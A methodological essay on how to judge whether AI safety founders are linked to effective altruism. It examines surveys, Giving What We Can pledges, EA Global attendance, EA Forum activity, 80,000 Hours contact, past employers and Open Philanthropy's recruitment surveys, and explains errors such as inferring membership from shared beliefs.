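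Adding that question wouldn't have been enough. The 18% who led organisations amount to 22 or 23 people, who may not all be founders. If half of them had said yes, the margin of error would have been about plus or minus 21 percentage points, even with a random sample. The sample wasn't random, because AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where effective altruists are more common than in the field as a whole.

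Other surveys of the field are less useful for classifying founders. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with safety concepts, and found that they fell into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) The consent form promised that Field would collect no personal information, so the answers can't be used to classify a named founder. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers in AI safety and ethics answered questions about their research area, collaborations, education and experience. Those answers can distinguish technical researchers from policy researchers, but they can't show who is an effective altruist.

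None of these surveys gives a usable share of founders who identify with effective altruism. A suitable survey would ask every founder on a fixed list whether they consider themselves an effective altruist now and, separately, whether they did when they started the organisation. It would need to offer "partly" and "prefer not to say" as answers. The wording would matter, since more people would presumably agree that effective altruism had influenced them than that they were effective altruists.

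### Inferring a link from beliefs

Without a founder's own statement, people often argue from the founder's views. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. Effective altruists hold certain views, such as that AI could cause human extinction and that preventing this should be a priority.
2. The founder holds those views.
3. Therefore, the founder is EA-linked.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Vegans oppose factory farming, but many people who oppose factory farming eat meat. To make the argument valid, you would have to reverse the first premise, so that everyone who holds the views is linked to effective altruism. The reversed premise is much harder to defend and close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

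Shared beliefs can still be evidence of a link to effective altruism, and they are stronger evidence when fewer people outside the movement hold them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers are effective altruists. If 80 of the effective altruists and 270 of the others think AI could cause extinction, 23% of the researchers with that view are effective altruists. A more distinctive view is that donors should compare AI risk with malaria and factory farming by how large, tractable and neglected each problem is. If 50 of the effective altruists and 9 of the others hold that view, 85% of the researchers who hold it are effective altruists.

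The belief that AI is dangerous is almost no evidence that an AI safety founder is linked to effective altruism (EA). Nearly all such founders hold it, since few people would start an AI safety organisation otherwise. A criterion based on this belief would classify almost the whole field as EA-linked, even if EA had never influenced it.

The first premise is also less certain than it sounds. The effective altruists in AE Studio's sample rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, and only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. They also overestimated how highly other effective altruists rated AI and other existential risks, predicting an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale when the actual average was 3.84. A journalist relying on the movement's reputation could easily make the same mistake. Researchers who run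 a larger survey of the movement disputed part of this result. In their data, AI risk ranked near the top overall, and highly involved members ranked it even higher. Either way, a large minority of effective altruists don't hold the views that critics use to identify them.

The second premise is harder to support when the evidence comes from a company rather than its founder. Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, argues that Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, reflects the "ultra-utilitarian" agenda of effective altruism. These ideas may have influence at the company, but a document written for a product doesn't show what each of Anthropic's seven founders believes. Philosophers were also arguing about utilitarianism long before effective altruism got its name in 2011, and someone could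 start to worry about the welfare of machines by reading about consciousness.

### Other routes to the same concern

The belief criterion works poorly for people who are known to have reached their views by a route other than effective altruism. Campos and Schiff describe transhumanism, a movement that takes a positive view of a "post-human" future, as the first component of the field's culture. Before he published *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had discussed transhumanism and other subjects on mailing lists for more than a decade with members of MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Judged by their beliefs alone, Yudkowsky and his colleagues would have been EA-linked in 2005, six years before effective altruism had a name. If anything, effective altruists took up ideas that people like Yudkowsky had already worked out.

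*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who spent his career developing neural networks, as telling *Rolling Stone* that he considered the possibility of AI replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. It also quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that extinction wasn't in the very distant future, and that other issues would stop mattering once humans were extinct.

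People with or without ties to effective altruism could have made either statement, so neither quotation is evidence of the speaker's ties to the movement, though a critic could present it as such. A researcher would have to look for separate evidence, such as the fact that Tegmark's institute endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition.

Tegmark's remark also shows that worrying about extinction doesn't require longtermism. If extinction might be near, it threatens people alive today, so a founder who doesn't consider future generations still has a strong reason to want to prevent it.

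### TESCREAL and the "EA formation"

Some critics avoid the question of who is an effective altruist by describing a larger group. The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who in 2024 grouped seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. Silva draws on their account in arguing that AI safety neglects racism. The letters stand for:

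- transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people exceed human limits;
- Extropianism, an optimistic branch of transhumanism from the 1980s and 1990s;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon surpass ours and transform the world;
- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligent life spreading through space;
- Rationalism, the community around LessWrong;
- Effective Altruism;
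- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies connect prominent people and organisations in AI safety to the eugenics movement, partly through ideas about IQ. They also see a pattern familiar from religion, in which people expect the same technology to bring either paradise or the apocalypse. This would help explain why some people who fear superintelligence are trying to build it first.

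One objection to the acronym TESCREAL is that it groups together people who disagree. In AE Studio's surveys, more than 60% of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which someone eager for the singularity would oppose. Most of the effective altruists surveyed didn't think longtermist causes should come first, although the acronym includes both effective altruism and longtermism. The two samples also differed in their moral values, with the effective altruists scoring higher on compassion and the alignment researchers higher on liberty.

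Gebru and Torres reasonably answer that their claim is about ancestry. Political parties that grew out of the same movement can still be rivals. But shared ancestry doesn't show whether a particular founder is an effective altruist. A transhumanist with no connection to effective altruism still fits the TESCREAL label, so a count of people who fit it will be at least as high as a count of effective altruists, and probably much higher. It is therefore a mistake to report the share of people who fit the label as the share who are "EA-linked".

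Silva used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. These figures measure what safety researchers study, not how many founders subscribe to any of the seven ideologies, and researchers could have neglected those harms for many reasons.

Rao's "EA formation" is broader still. He considers effective altruism in the narrow sense to be one part of a formation that extends through philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. In his view, its boundaries are so porous that arguments about membership "rapidly become scholastic". He cares about who has been shaped by a recognisable set of ideas and methods and now acts on them. He thinks one mark of the formation is a habit of expressing uncertainty in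 numbers, such as 60% confidence instead of 80%, while rarely doubting the assumptions behind them.

This criterion is better than shared opinions in one respect, because Rao considers how people formed their views. A scientist who came to fear AI through her own research needn't belong to the formation just because she agrees with its members. Rao is also describing influence, and people can absorb a movement's methods without joining it.

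However, Rao's definition is circular when used to count founders, because it includes AI safety in the formation from the start. Anyone who used it to calculate how much of AI safety belongs to the formation would get 100%, whatever the founders believed. Removing AI safety from the definition would fix this, but the analyst would then need evidence of how each founder came to their views, such as an early essay or an interview about why they started the organisation. With that evidence, the analyst would classify Yudkowsky as a founder of rationalism who influenced effective altruism, and someone who changed careers after reading MacAskill as influenced by effective altruism, even if the two now agreed about everything.

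## Pledges, conferences, forum accounts and 80,000 Hours

A founder's actions are often easier to establish than the origins of their views. A participation record is public evidence of taking part in effective altruism, such as a pledge, a conference talk, a forum account or a podcast appearance. Most of these records are dated, so an analyst can check whether they came before or after the founder started an organisation. But people leave these records for many reasons, and plenty of effective altruists leave none.

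### The Giving What We Can pledge

Giving What We Can offers several pledges, and the amounts they require vary widely. Giving What We Can's *The 🔸10% Pledge* describes the main one as a public commitment to give at least 10% of income, until retirement, to the organisations the giver believes can use it best. People who take the Trial Pledge choose their own percentage and a period of six months to five years.

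Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* reports that 11,476 people had made a lifetime commitment by mid-November 2026. Another 1,819 were on a Trial Pledge, and 5,694 had completed one. The same page has a numbered list of members with the month each signed. The pledge is the easiest participation record to check because an analyst can search the list for a founder's name.

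People on the pledge list have promised to give, but the promise doesn't mention effective altruism. They can give to any charity they sincerely believe is among the most effective. A churchgoer who already gave a tenth of her income to a hospital, and thought no charity did more good, could sign without changing her giving. The first 18 names include Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Peter Singer, but also Rachel Glennerster and Michael Kremer, economists known for their research on poverty. An analyst would need other evidence to say whether either economist identifies with the movement.

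The list also misses people. Giving What We Can's *Our Community* explains that a member's name might not appear because they resigned, their Trial Pledge ended, they asked for their data to be deleted, or they chose to be anonymous or use a pseudonym. A founder who signed in 2015, started an organisation in 2019 and resigned in 2023 would not appear on today's list, so an analyst would have to search archived copies to see that they were a member when they founded it. People who retire or die usually stay on the list. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley, who founded the AI Objectives Institute and died in 2022, is still listed eighth.

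Founders may have a particular reason to resign. Giving What We Can's *How permanent is a giving pledge?* accepts withdrawal in cases of hardship, or when someone finds a way to do more good, such as founding a nonprofit that would take all their money. A founder who resigned for the second reason would disappear from the list because they had followed the movement's own reasoning.

Most effective altruists probably never sign a pledge. In the movement's 2017 survey, 476 of the 1,843 respondents, about a quarter, said they were members of Giving What We Can. If founders are similar, a rule that required a pledge would miss about three in four founders who belong to the movement.

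### Two early signatories

Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the pledge, and Amanda Askell, the philosopher and early Anthropic employee, was the 67th. Giving What We Can's *Our History* dates the organisation's launch to November 2009 and puts its membership at 64 a year later. Amodei probably signed within that first year and Askell soon after, though they could have signed later if the numbers shifted when other people resigned.

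Early Giving What We Can pledges are firm evidence of a past commitment. Very few people had heard of the organisation in 2010, so nobody signed because it was fashionable. But the effective altruism movement had no name then, and the pledge wasn't about AI. In July 2011 it committed people to give to organisations that "fight poverty in developing countries". Giving What We Can didn't widen it to cover any way of improving others' lives until late 2014, after a long argument among members who feared this would dilute it.

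The pledge is much weaker evidence of what Amodei thought when he co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and weaker still of what he thinks now. The AFP story published by eNCA in November 2026 reported that people consider him a key figure in the movement's early days, but that he now distances himself from it. Using the three dates from earlier, an analyst could code him as "yes" for ever linked based on the signature alone, but "unknown" for linked at founding without other evidence.

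People also don't always keep the pledges they sign. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) found that only about 30% of people who took the 10% Pledge were recording donations five years later. Members don't have to record what they give, and some say on the EA Forum that they keep the pledge without reporting it. But when Giving What We Can surveyed people who had recorded nothing, it found no meaningful sign that most of them were donating. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* concluded that people drop out even faster than it had estimated. So a ten-year-old signature on its own is poor evidence that the signer still gives, let alone that they still feel part of a movement.

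### EA Global

Anyone can take the pledge, but people have to apply to attend EA Global. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* explains that EA Global is mostly for people who understand the movement's core ideas well and are taking significant action because of them, such as choosing a job or a thesis topic. Local organisers run the EAGx conferences, which are for a broader audience and have separate admissions.

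Attendance is weaker evidence than this process suggests, because although a member of staff judges whether each applicant understands effective altruism, the Centre admits most of them. Its standards have also changed, so attendance in one year doesn't mean quite the same as attendance in another. West, Mayhew and Wise, in *More info on EA Global admissions*, recalled that in 2016 most applicants who were reasonably involved in the movement got in. Within a few years the Centre was turning away people who had been involved for some time and knew a lot about it. It approved 68% of 1,414 applications in 2019 and 84% of 3,460 in 2024.

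In 2024 the Centre began to give less weight to conference applicants' knowledge of effective altruism when they had a lot of work experience. It sometimes admits people who know little about the movement but have rare skills or unusual influence, and a successful AI safety founder could easily qualify on those grounds. A would-be founder might do worse, since one of the Centre's examples of an application it might reject is from someone who writes only that they plan to start an AI safety organisation, with no details or relevant experience. The Centre adds that its decisions aren't meant as judgements of anyone's relationship to effective altruism, but an analyst who counted attendance as a link to the movement would be treating them that way.

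Attendance also doesn't show that someone agrees with the movement about AI. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the New York conference in October 2026, told AFP that he had at first found its interest in AI "a little bit off-putting". He had since changed his mind, but others may not have. At the same event, Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit, described effective altruism as "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". By that description, a founder could share the values, attend the conference and still answer "no" when asked if they were an effective altruist.

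An analyst usually can't see who attended a conference. Attendees create profiles in an event app, but the Centre gives access only to people it has accepted. Outsiders mostly see the speakers, because talks and programmes are public. Speaking requires more work than attending, but it doesn't necessarily show greater commitment to effective altruism. The Centre chooses the content of EA Global and may invite an expert from outside the movement because attendees would learn from them. People can also offer to speak through an online form.

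A recruitment stand at an effective altruism conference shows that the organisation expects to find suitable staff among effective altruists. This could be useful for a study of hiring, but it is little evidence of why the founder started the organisation, since the same founder may also recruit at machine learning conferences.

Suppose that 40 of 100 founders have attended EA Global and 12 of those 40 have given talks. An analyst who searched the programmes and coded everyone else as "no" would report that 12% had attended. The correct coding would be 12 "yes" and 88 "unknown", unless some of the 88 had mentioned their attendance elsewhere. Cost also keeps some committed people away. In 2024, 216 people with places cancelled because they couldn't afford to go, so a founder's absence may not reflect their beliefs.

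Attending several EA Global conferences in one year is also weaker evidence of a link than it may seem, because a single assessment can cover them all. According to *EA Global 2026*, the announcement that opened applications for the year, one successful application gave access to all three of that year's conferences, in San Francisco, London and New York.

### The EA Forum

A forum account can reflect anything from brief curiosity to ten years of involvement. Opening one is free and takes a few minutes, and people might do so to reply to a single post, perhaps one about their own organisation. The *Stanford Review*, a student publication, has cited a forum account and a conference talk as evidence of links to the movement, but an account shows little about its owner's involvement unless one also reads what they wrote there.

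Many organisations post on the forum only to announce something. One post announced the release of *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways of making better predictions. Authors who write about existential risk have a reason to advertise their work to effective altruists, and they might also post the same text on LessWrong and send it to a newsletter. Such an announcement shows that the authors expected to find readers on the forum. An analyst who treated it as participation would also have to count every newsletter they used.

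Regular posting is better evidence. Each account's public profile lists its dated posts and comments, so an analyst can see what a founder was discussing before they started their organisation. Max Klijnstra's profile, for instance, includes comments about Giving What We Can's plans. In one, Klijnstra explained that people had signed 1,080 new 10% Pledges in 2025. A few such comments are enough to show that the writer is closely involved. For founders, an analyst might require at least ten substantial comments over a year or more, all before the founding date. The threshold is arbitrary, but it would exclude people who had posted only one announcement.

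Accounts run by organisations shouldn't count for any individual. A communications officer who joined years after the founders left may have written every post. An analyst classifying organisations can count the account for the organisation, but counting it for each of four co-founders would record four links based on one person's work.

Critics also use the forum. When the Centre explained its admissions policy there, one user said it was elitist for a small group to choose "high-quality" participants. Another complained about having to jump through hoops, but said that an easier application would encourage them to attend and contribute again. An analyst therefore can't treat criticism as proof that someone is an outsider, or posting as proof that they are a supporter.

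Searching the forum for a founder's name can miss someone who has written hundreds of comments under a pseudonym. Other founders read the forum every week without opening an account. An analyst can't distinguish either group from people who have never visited the site, so a missing account should usually be coded "unknown".

### Contact with 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours runs a podcast and a job board and advises people individually. A journalist could say that a podcast guest, an advisee, an organisation listed on the job board and an employee all have "ties to 80,000 Hours", though they have little else in common.

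Podcast guests are invited because the hosts find their work interesting. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, about the results of a tournament his institute had run. We can't tell from the invitation whether he considers himself an effective altruist. Some guests plainly came from outside effective altruism. Counting every guest as EA-linked would include Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971 and appeared in 2018 to talk about nuclear war, a danger he had been campaigning about since long before effective altruism existed.

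People choose to seek career advice, so taking it is closer to participation. But 80,000 Hours now offers its advice to people with no interest in the movement. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* asks visitors whether they work at a leading AI company, hold a position of public influence or have professional skills that could affect how AI gets built or used, but not whether they are effective altruists. One person quoted on the page had been heavily involved in the movement before getting advice. Another describes an adviser who introduced them to the chief of staff of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, where they had a job within a few weeks. The advice helped that person join SaferAI, but it gives an analyst no information about SaferAI's founders.

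Advice is private, so outsiders normally learn about it from a testimonial or from the person who received it. *What should you do next?*, a page that advertises 80,000 Hours' advising, mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, and Jade Leung, another former OpenAI employee who became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours presents them as examples of how people from AI companies have used their influence, and does not say that it advised either of them. An analyst could easily record both as advisees because their names appear close to the testimonials, but on this evidence the right code for each is "unknown".

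A listing on the 80,000 Hours job board requires even less from a founder, because 80,000 Hours chooses which vacancies to recommend and the listing reflects its opinion of the job. Counting listings as links would also be circular, since 80,000 Hours looks for jobs that reduce risks from AI and so would list many AI safety organisations whoever founded them. Employment at 80,000 Hours is much stronger evidence than any of these kinds of contact, but it belongs with a founder's work history.

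### Asking everyone the same question

Researchers can ask people directly about their links to effective altruism instead of relying on public information. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger discussed on the podcast. They made forecasts about dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The organisers asked participants whether they had ever attended an effective altruism meetup, and 42% of the experts had, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

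The experts gave much higher estimates of the risk of extinction than the superforecasters, possibly because people already worried about these risks were more likely to take part as experts. The meetup figures support this explanation but don't prove it, since learning about a danger at work could lead someone both to fear it and to attend a meetup. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It found that the experts, who had more contact with effective altruism, had performed about as well overall as the superforecasters. These short-term results don't settle which group was right about extinction.

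The 42% comes from a group of experts that included specialists in other dangers and wasn't a random sample of any field, so it shouldn't be quoted as the share of AI safety experts who are effective altruists. The question also set a low bar, since someone who went to one meetup in 2016 would answer "yes", as would someone who had organised meetups every month for a decade.

The same question would still be worth asking founders, because it covers local events that leave no public record and everyone who answers gets a definite code. Adding "how many?" and "before you started your organisation?" would separate event organisers from casual attendees and exclude founders who first attended after their organisation was running.

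### Whether costlier acts are better evidence

People who look for signs of commitment often assume that an act reveals more when it requires more of the person. The table lists the records roughly by how much each required of the founder. The times are estimates.

| Record | Cost to the founder | Why an outsider might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing on the 80,000 Hours job board | None | 80,000 Hours liked the job |
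| Forum account | A few minutes | To reply to one post |
| Cross-posted announcement | Less than an hour | To find readers or applicants |
| 80,000 Hours podcast interview | A few hours | To discuss research or a book |
| 80,000 Hours career advice | An application and a conversation | To find work in AI safety |
| Attending EA Global | Two or three days, and up to $500 plus travel | To recruit or meet people in the field |
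| Speaking at EA Global | The same days, plus preparation | The organisers wanted an outside expert |
| Regular forum posting | Many hours over months or years | To argue with the movement |
| 10% Pledge, if kept | A tenth of income until retirement | To give more to charity |

The top and bottom of the table fit the assumption quite well. A job listing provides almost no evidence, while few people would give up a tenth of their income for decades without caring about the reasons. Whitfield estimates that the average pledger donates about $100,000 before retiring, even allowing for those who stop.

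The assumption works less well in between. As with beliefs, what matters is how much more common an act is inside the movement than outside it, and a higher cost only helps if it puts off outsiders more. Suppose that 40 of 100 founders belong to the movement and 60 don't:

| Record | Founders in the movement who have it | Other founders who have it | Share counted as EA-linked | Share of those counted who belong |
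|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum account | 30 | 20 | 50% | 60% |
| EA Global talk | 12 | 8 | 20% | 60% |
| 10% Pledge | 9 | 1 | 10% | 90% |

In this example, giving a conference talk takes far more effort than opening a forum account but is no better as evidence that a founder belongs to the movement, because the organisers also invite outsiders. A pledge is much better evidence, but 31 of the 40 founders who belong have not taken one. None of the three measures gives the true share of 40%. Even if both checked every founder correctly, a critic who counted accounts would report a share five times as high as a defender who counted pledges.

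Taking part in a conference also demands more of some people than of others. A $500 ticket is a serious expense for a student but a trivial one for the founder of a well-funded company, which will probably pay for it. Speaking may take just one afternoon for a famous scientist who gives talks every week.

Keeping the pledge is expensive, but the public list records only who signed it, which costs nothing. Giving What We Can's 2025 evaluation found that people who took a Trial Pledge first were much more likely to stick with the 10% Pledge than the average pledger, perhaps because they already knew what giving was like. To use the pledge as a costly signal, an analyst would need to know whether the founder still donates, and usually only the founder can say.

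Records of a founder's links to effective altruism often come from the same chain of events, so requiring two or more may not be safer than relying on one. The Centre's advice on applying to EA Global includes the example of an applicant whose 80,000 Hours adviser recommended the conference, and the Centre asks for the adviser's name so that it can check. A founder could have spoken to an adviser in 2019, attended a conference by that summer and opened a forum account by the autumn to write about it. An analyst would count three links, although all of them began with one conversation.

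## Past employers, routes into the field and personal ties

A founder who worked at 80,000 Hours for three years spent far more time on it than any guest on its podcast, and job dates are usually public. Few histories are that clear, because founders have also taken courses, held short fellowships and shared offices with effective altruists, and some have married or lived with them. People often describe all these ties by saying that a founder "came out of" effective altruism.

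### Jobs, incubators and training programmes

A job at one of the movement's institutions, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, is good evidence that a founder was once involved. It isn't conclusive, because these institutions also employ accountants and web developers, who may have taken the job only for the working conditions, so an analyst should record the role as well as the dates.

Deciding which employers count is harder. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people about 34 organisations, publications and meeting places that it considered EA or EA-adjacent, including OpenAI. An analyst using that list would count everyone who left OpenAI to start an AI safety organisation, including the people who formed Anthropic soon afterwards. A list limited to organisations that say they belong to the movement would exclude these founders unless they had also worked at one of those organisations.

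Incubation links one organisation to another. An incubator might employ a new group's first staff or let it operate under an existing legal identity. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center. That history links METR to effective altruism only if the Center is EA-linked, so the analyst has to classify the incubator first. It is also weak evidence about individual founders, who may have joined the incubator for different reasons.

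A place on a training programme is weaker evidence of belief than a job, even when funders from the movement pay for the programme. Students on scholarships needn't share the donor's politics, and many don't know who the donor is. MATS, a research training programme, mainly offers newcomers time and a mentor. It reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. It has grown from 15 participants to 175, according to *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a BlueDot Impact podcast interview with Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS. If a place on MATS counts as a link, the EA-linked share of founders could keep rising even if the movement stopped recruiting.

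Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, includes his account of what led him to do so. Someone handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. In 2022 he began doing safety research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and in early 2023 he paused his doctorate to join MATS. He says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed his research plans and found his first colleagues. His list of what mattered most includes people who already worked on AI safety, but he doesn't mention effective altruism. His account is strong evidence that MATS helped to create Apollo, but it provides almost no evidence about whether he has ever considered himself an effective altruist.

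Rachel Weinberg, who founded an AI conference called The Curve, is easier to classify. She says in the same post that friends got her into effective altruism in high school, and she later started a group at her university. She was clearly linked to the movement before she founded the conference, though she doesn't say whether she still felt part of it by then.

Kidd's link is just as clear. BlueDot Impact describes how discovering effective altruism during his doctorate redirected his career, and he co-organised a group at the University of Queensland. But he isn't a founder of MATS under the definition used here. Full-time students at Stanford started it, and Kidd joined after taking part in an early round and sending one of the organisers a document on how to improve it. An analyst would wrongly count him as a founder if they assumed that a podcast episode about founders was an interview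 with a founder.

### When a founder has moved on

Suppose someone worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2015 to 2017, then spent six years as an engineer at Google before starting an AI safety company. She may have first heard the argument that AI could be dangerous while at the Centre. But few people would call her company "Google-linked", even though her years at Google could easily have changed her views more than her time at the Centre did.

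A founder's origins matter most to a claim about history if the founder would otherwise have done something else. Hobbhahn thinks that Apollo depended on MATS. Another person quoted in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says that a grant and a fellowship sped up their career in AI governance, but that they would probably have ended up there anyway. Both are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and people may give too much credit to programmes they enjoyed.

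An analyst can apply more than one rule by recording each founder's past employers, the roles held and the number of years between leaving each job and founding the organisation. The engineer would then count as linked under "ever worked for an EA organisation" but not under "worked for one in the five years before founding". Reporting the share of founders linked under each rule would show how much of the total comes from old jobs.

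### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Job histories can't show what influenced people before their first job, so someone has to ask them. Open Philanthropy did so in a survey between September and November 2020, to help it decide which recruitment efforts to fund. Eli Rose and his colleague Claire Zabel ran the survey, and Rose wrote up the results.

Open Philanthropy found people to survey by asking advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend those whose careers looked likely to do a great deal of good for the long-term future, and nobody could volunteer. It suggested that advisers name someone only if they would rather give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation than see that person blocked from the field. The organisers mainly wanted people whose promise had become apparent since mid-2017. They also wanted people who knew enough about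 effective altruism, or were close enough to someone in the community, that a long questionnaire about it wouldn't feel strange.

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take its survey, and 217 replied. That response rate of about 90% is unusually high for a questionnaire that probably took three hours, even with a $200 payment. But it doesn't correct for how the organisers chose whom to invite. They could have left out an AI safety founder because that person had no connection to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy found that its respondents were much more engaged with the movement than those in that year's EA Survey, which is open to anyone involved, and attributed the difference to its selection process.

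The survey also defined "EA/EA-adjacent ideas" broadly, to include longtermism, work on global catastrophic risks and the parts of rationalism concerned with improving the world. Someone who had read only Bostrom, or a popular blog post about superintelligence, could therefore count as having an EA-adjacent origin without having heard of effective altruism. Like the belief criterion, this definition would cover nearly every AI safety founder.

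Open Philanthropy measured influence in four ways:

- Respondents named the four factors in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do.
- Rose counted how many people mentioned each influence anywhere in their written answers about what had shaped their lives, whether or not it was among their top four factors.
- Respondents rated the 34 listed influences. "Helped me a lot" scored 10 points, "helped" 3 and "slightly helped" 1, with matching negative scores for influences that had hindered them.
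- They picked the three items on that list that had helped them most.

The results depended on whether people saw the list. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when they did, but 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted. It also knew who had given each answer, and respondents might have hoped for its funding one day. Local and student EA groups ranked first or level with 80,000 Hours without prompting, but fourth or seventh with the list. When Rose examined 50 people's answers, about a fifth had named one organisation, book or group as a top factor in their lives and then preferred a different one once they saw the list. Likewise, a founder might give 80,000 Hours more credit if a journalist asked "Was 80,000 Hours important to you?" instead of "How did you get here?"

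Among influences that Rose could assign to a category, organisations received roughly 40% of the credit and specific people 30%. Books, blogs and other writing received 15%, and meetup groups and discussion sites together about 10%. 80,000 Hours and EA groups were both among the strongest influences on most of the measures. These percentages measure shares of credit rather than how many people each influence reached, so a student group that helped every respondent slightly but was decisive for very few would have received a small share.

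The categories also covered only 38% of the 867 factors that people listed. Counting vaguer answers such as "the EA community", Rose estimated that 45–50% of the factors were clearly connected to effective altruism or adjacent ideas. Although these people were chosen partly for their familiarity with the movement, about half the factors they listed were other things, such as supportive families and open-minded temperaments.

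Open Philanthropy found that a friend, partner, relative or similar contact played some part in how 79 of the 217 respondents (36%) first encountered these ideas. No individual introduced more than two respondents. The median year of first contact was 2015, two years before the period the organisers had meant to study, because people usually took two to four years to come to the advisers' attention.

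Rose also acknowledged that the survey mostly recorded success stories, so it missed people who had met effective altruists, disliked them and left. The results would not show whether any of those people later founded AI safety organisations by another route.

### Later surveys

The same funder repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% of them, without prompting, named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's recruitment team was funding among their top four influences. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named an EA Global or EAGx conference and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. These percentages are shares of people, but they overlap because each person could name four influences.

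The 60% can't be read as the share who came through effective altruism, because the team also paid for programmes that teach AI safety to people with no interest in the movement. The term "university group" is also ambiguous, since some universities have separate AI safety groups. Two people profiled in the post say Harvard's group played a large part in their careers, and neither mentions effective altruism. The figure also comes from a convenience sample, drawn partly from organisations that do this kind of recruitment, and the funder didn't report founders separately.

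The routes have probably changed since the 2023 survey, whose answers mainly describe influences from 2020 to 2022. Only 2% of respondents named MATS, which was then new. The grantmaker who wrote the post thinks that many more people doing valuable work in AI safety arrived through effective altruism before 2023, and that people now more often encounter AI safety directly. This matters because the field turns over quickly. In AE Studio's 2024 sample, only about 40% of alignment researchers had been involved for two years or more. Founders may have been around longer, but a share calculated from the founders of 2018 shouldn't be applied to those of 2026.

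The latest EA Survey, from 2024, covers the route into effective altruism itself. Respondents most often first heard of the movement from a personal contact (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and a book, article or blog post (12.7%). About 8% first heard of it from a local or university group. When respondents could choose several things that had been important in getting them involved, 59.2% chose 80,000 Hours and 45% chose personal contact with effective altruists. The reported influence of 80,000 Hours therefore depends heavily on which of the two questions a writer cites.

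Some of that reflects where the respondents came from, since 80,000 Hours also advertised the survey. Excluding the people it referred to the survey lowered its share of first contacts from 15.8% to 11.5%. The largest change over time was for LessWrong, the rationalist site, which had introduced 39.1% of respondents in the 2014 survey but fewer than 10% in 2024. Founders who joined the movement early are therefore more likely than recent recruits to have a rationalist background, and an analyst who treats the two communities as separate will often have to classify these early founders twice.

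### The inversion error

*Please take the EA Survey 2024* invited responses from anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was at all engaged with it, "however loosely". The survey's results can show what share of effective altruists care about AI, but using them to estimate what share of people in AI safety are effective altruists would be an inversion error.

Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70% of respondents rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority. This is the share of surveyed effective altruists who prioritize AI risk, not the share of people in AI safety who are effective altruists. Roughly the same share gave global health and poverty that rating, but that doesn't mean 70% of the world's malaria researchers are effective altruists. The mistake is harder to notice in AI safety because the field is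 much smaller than global health, where the movement is only a small part.

To convert one share into the other, an analyst needs the size of both groups:

share of founders who are effective altruists = (number of effective altruists × share of them who are founders) ÷ total number of founders

The EA Survey can't supply the total number of founders, and nobody knows how many effective altruists there are. The two shares can even move in opposite directions, as in this invented example of everyone who works in the field:

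| | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of them working on AI safety | 3% | 10% |
| Effective altruists working on AI safety | 60 | 600 |
| Everyone working on AI safety | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share of the field who are effective altruists | 60% | 30% |

Over these ten years the movement became much more focused on AI, while its share of the AI safety field halved. Someone who saw only the rise from 3% to 10% might report that effective altruists were taking over the field.

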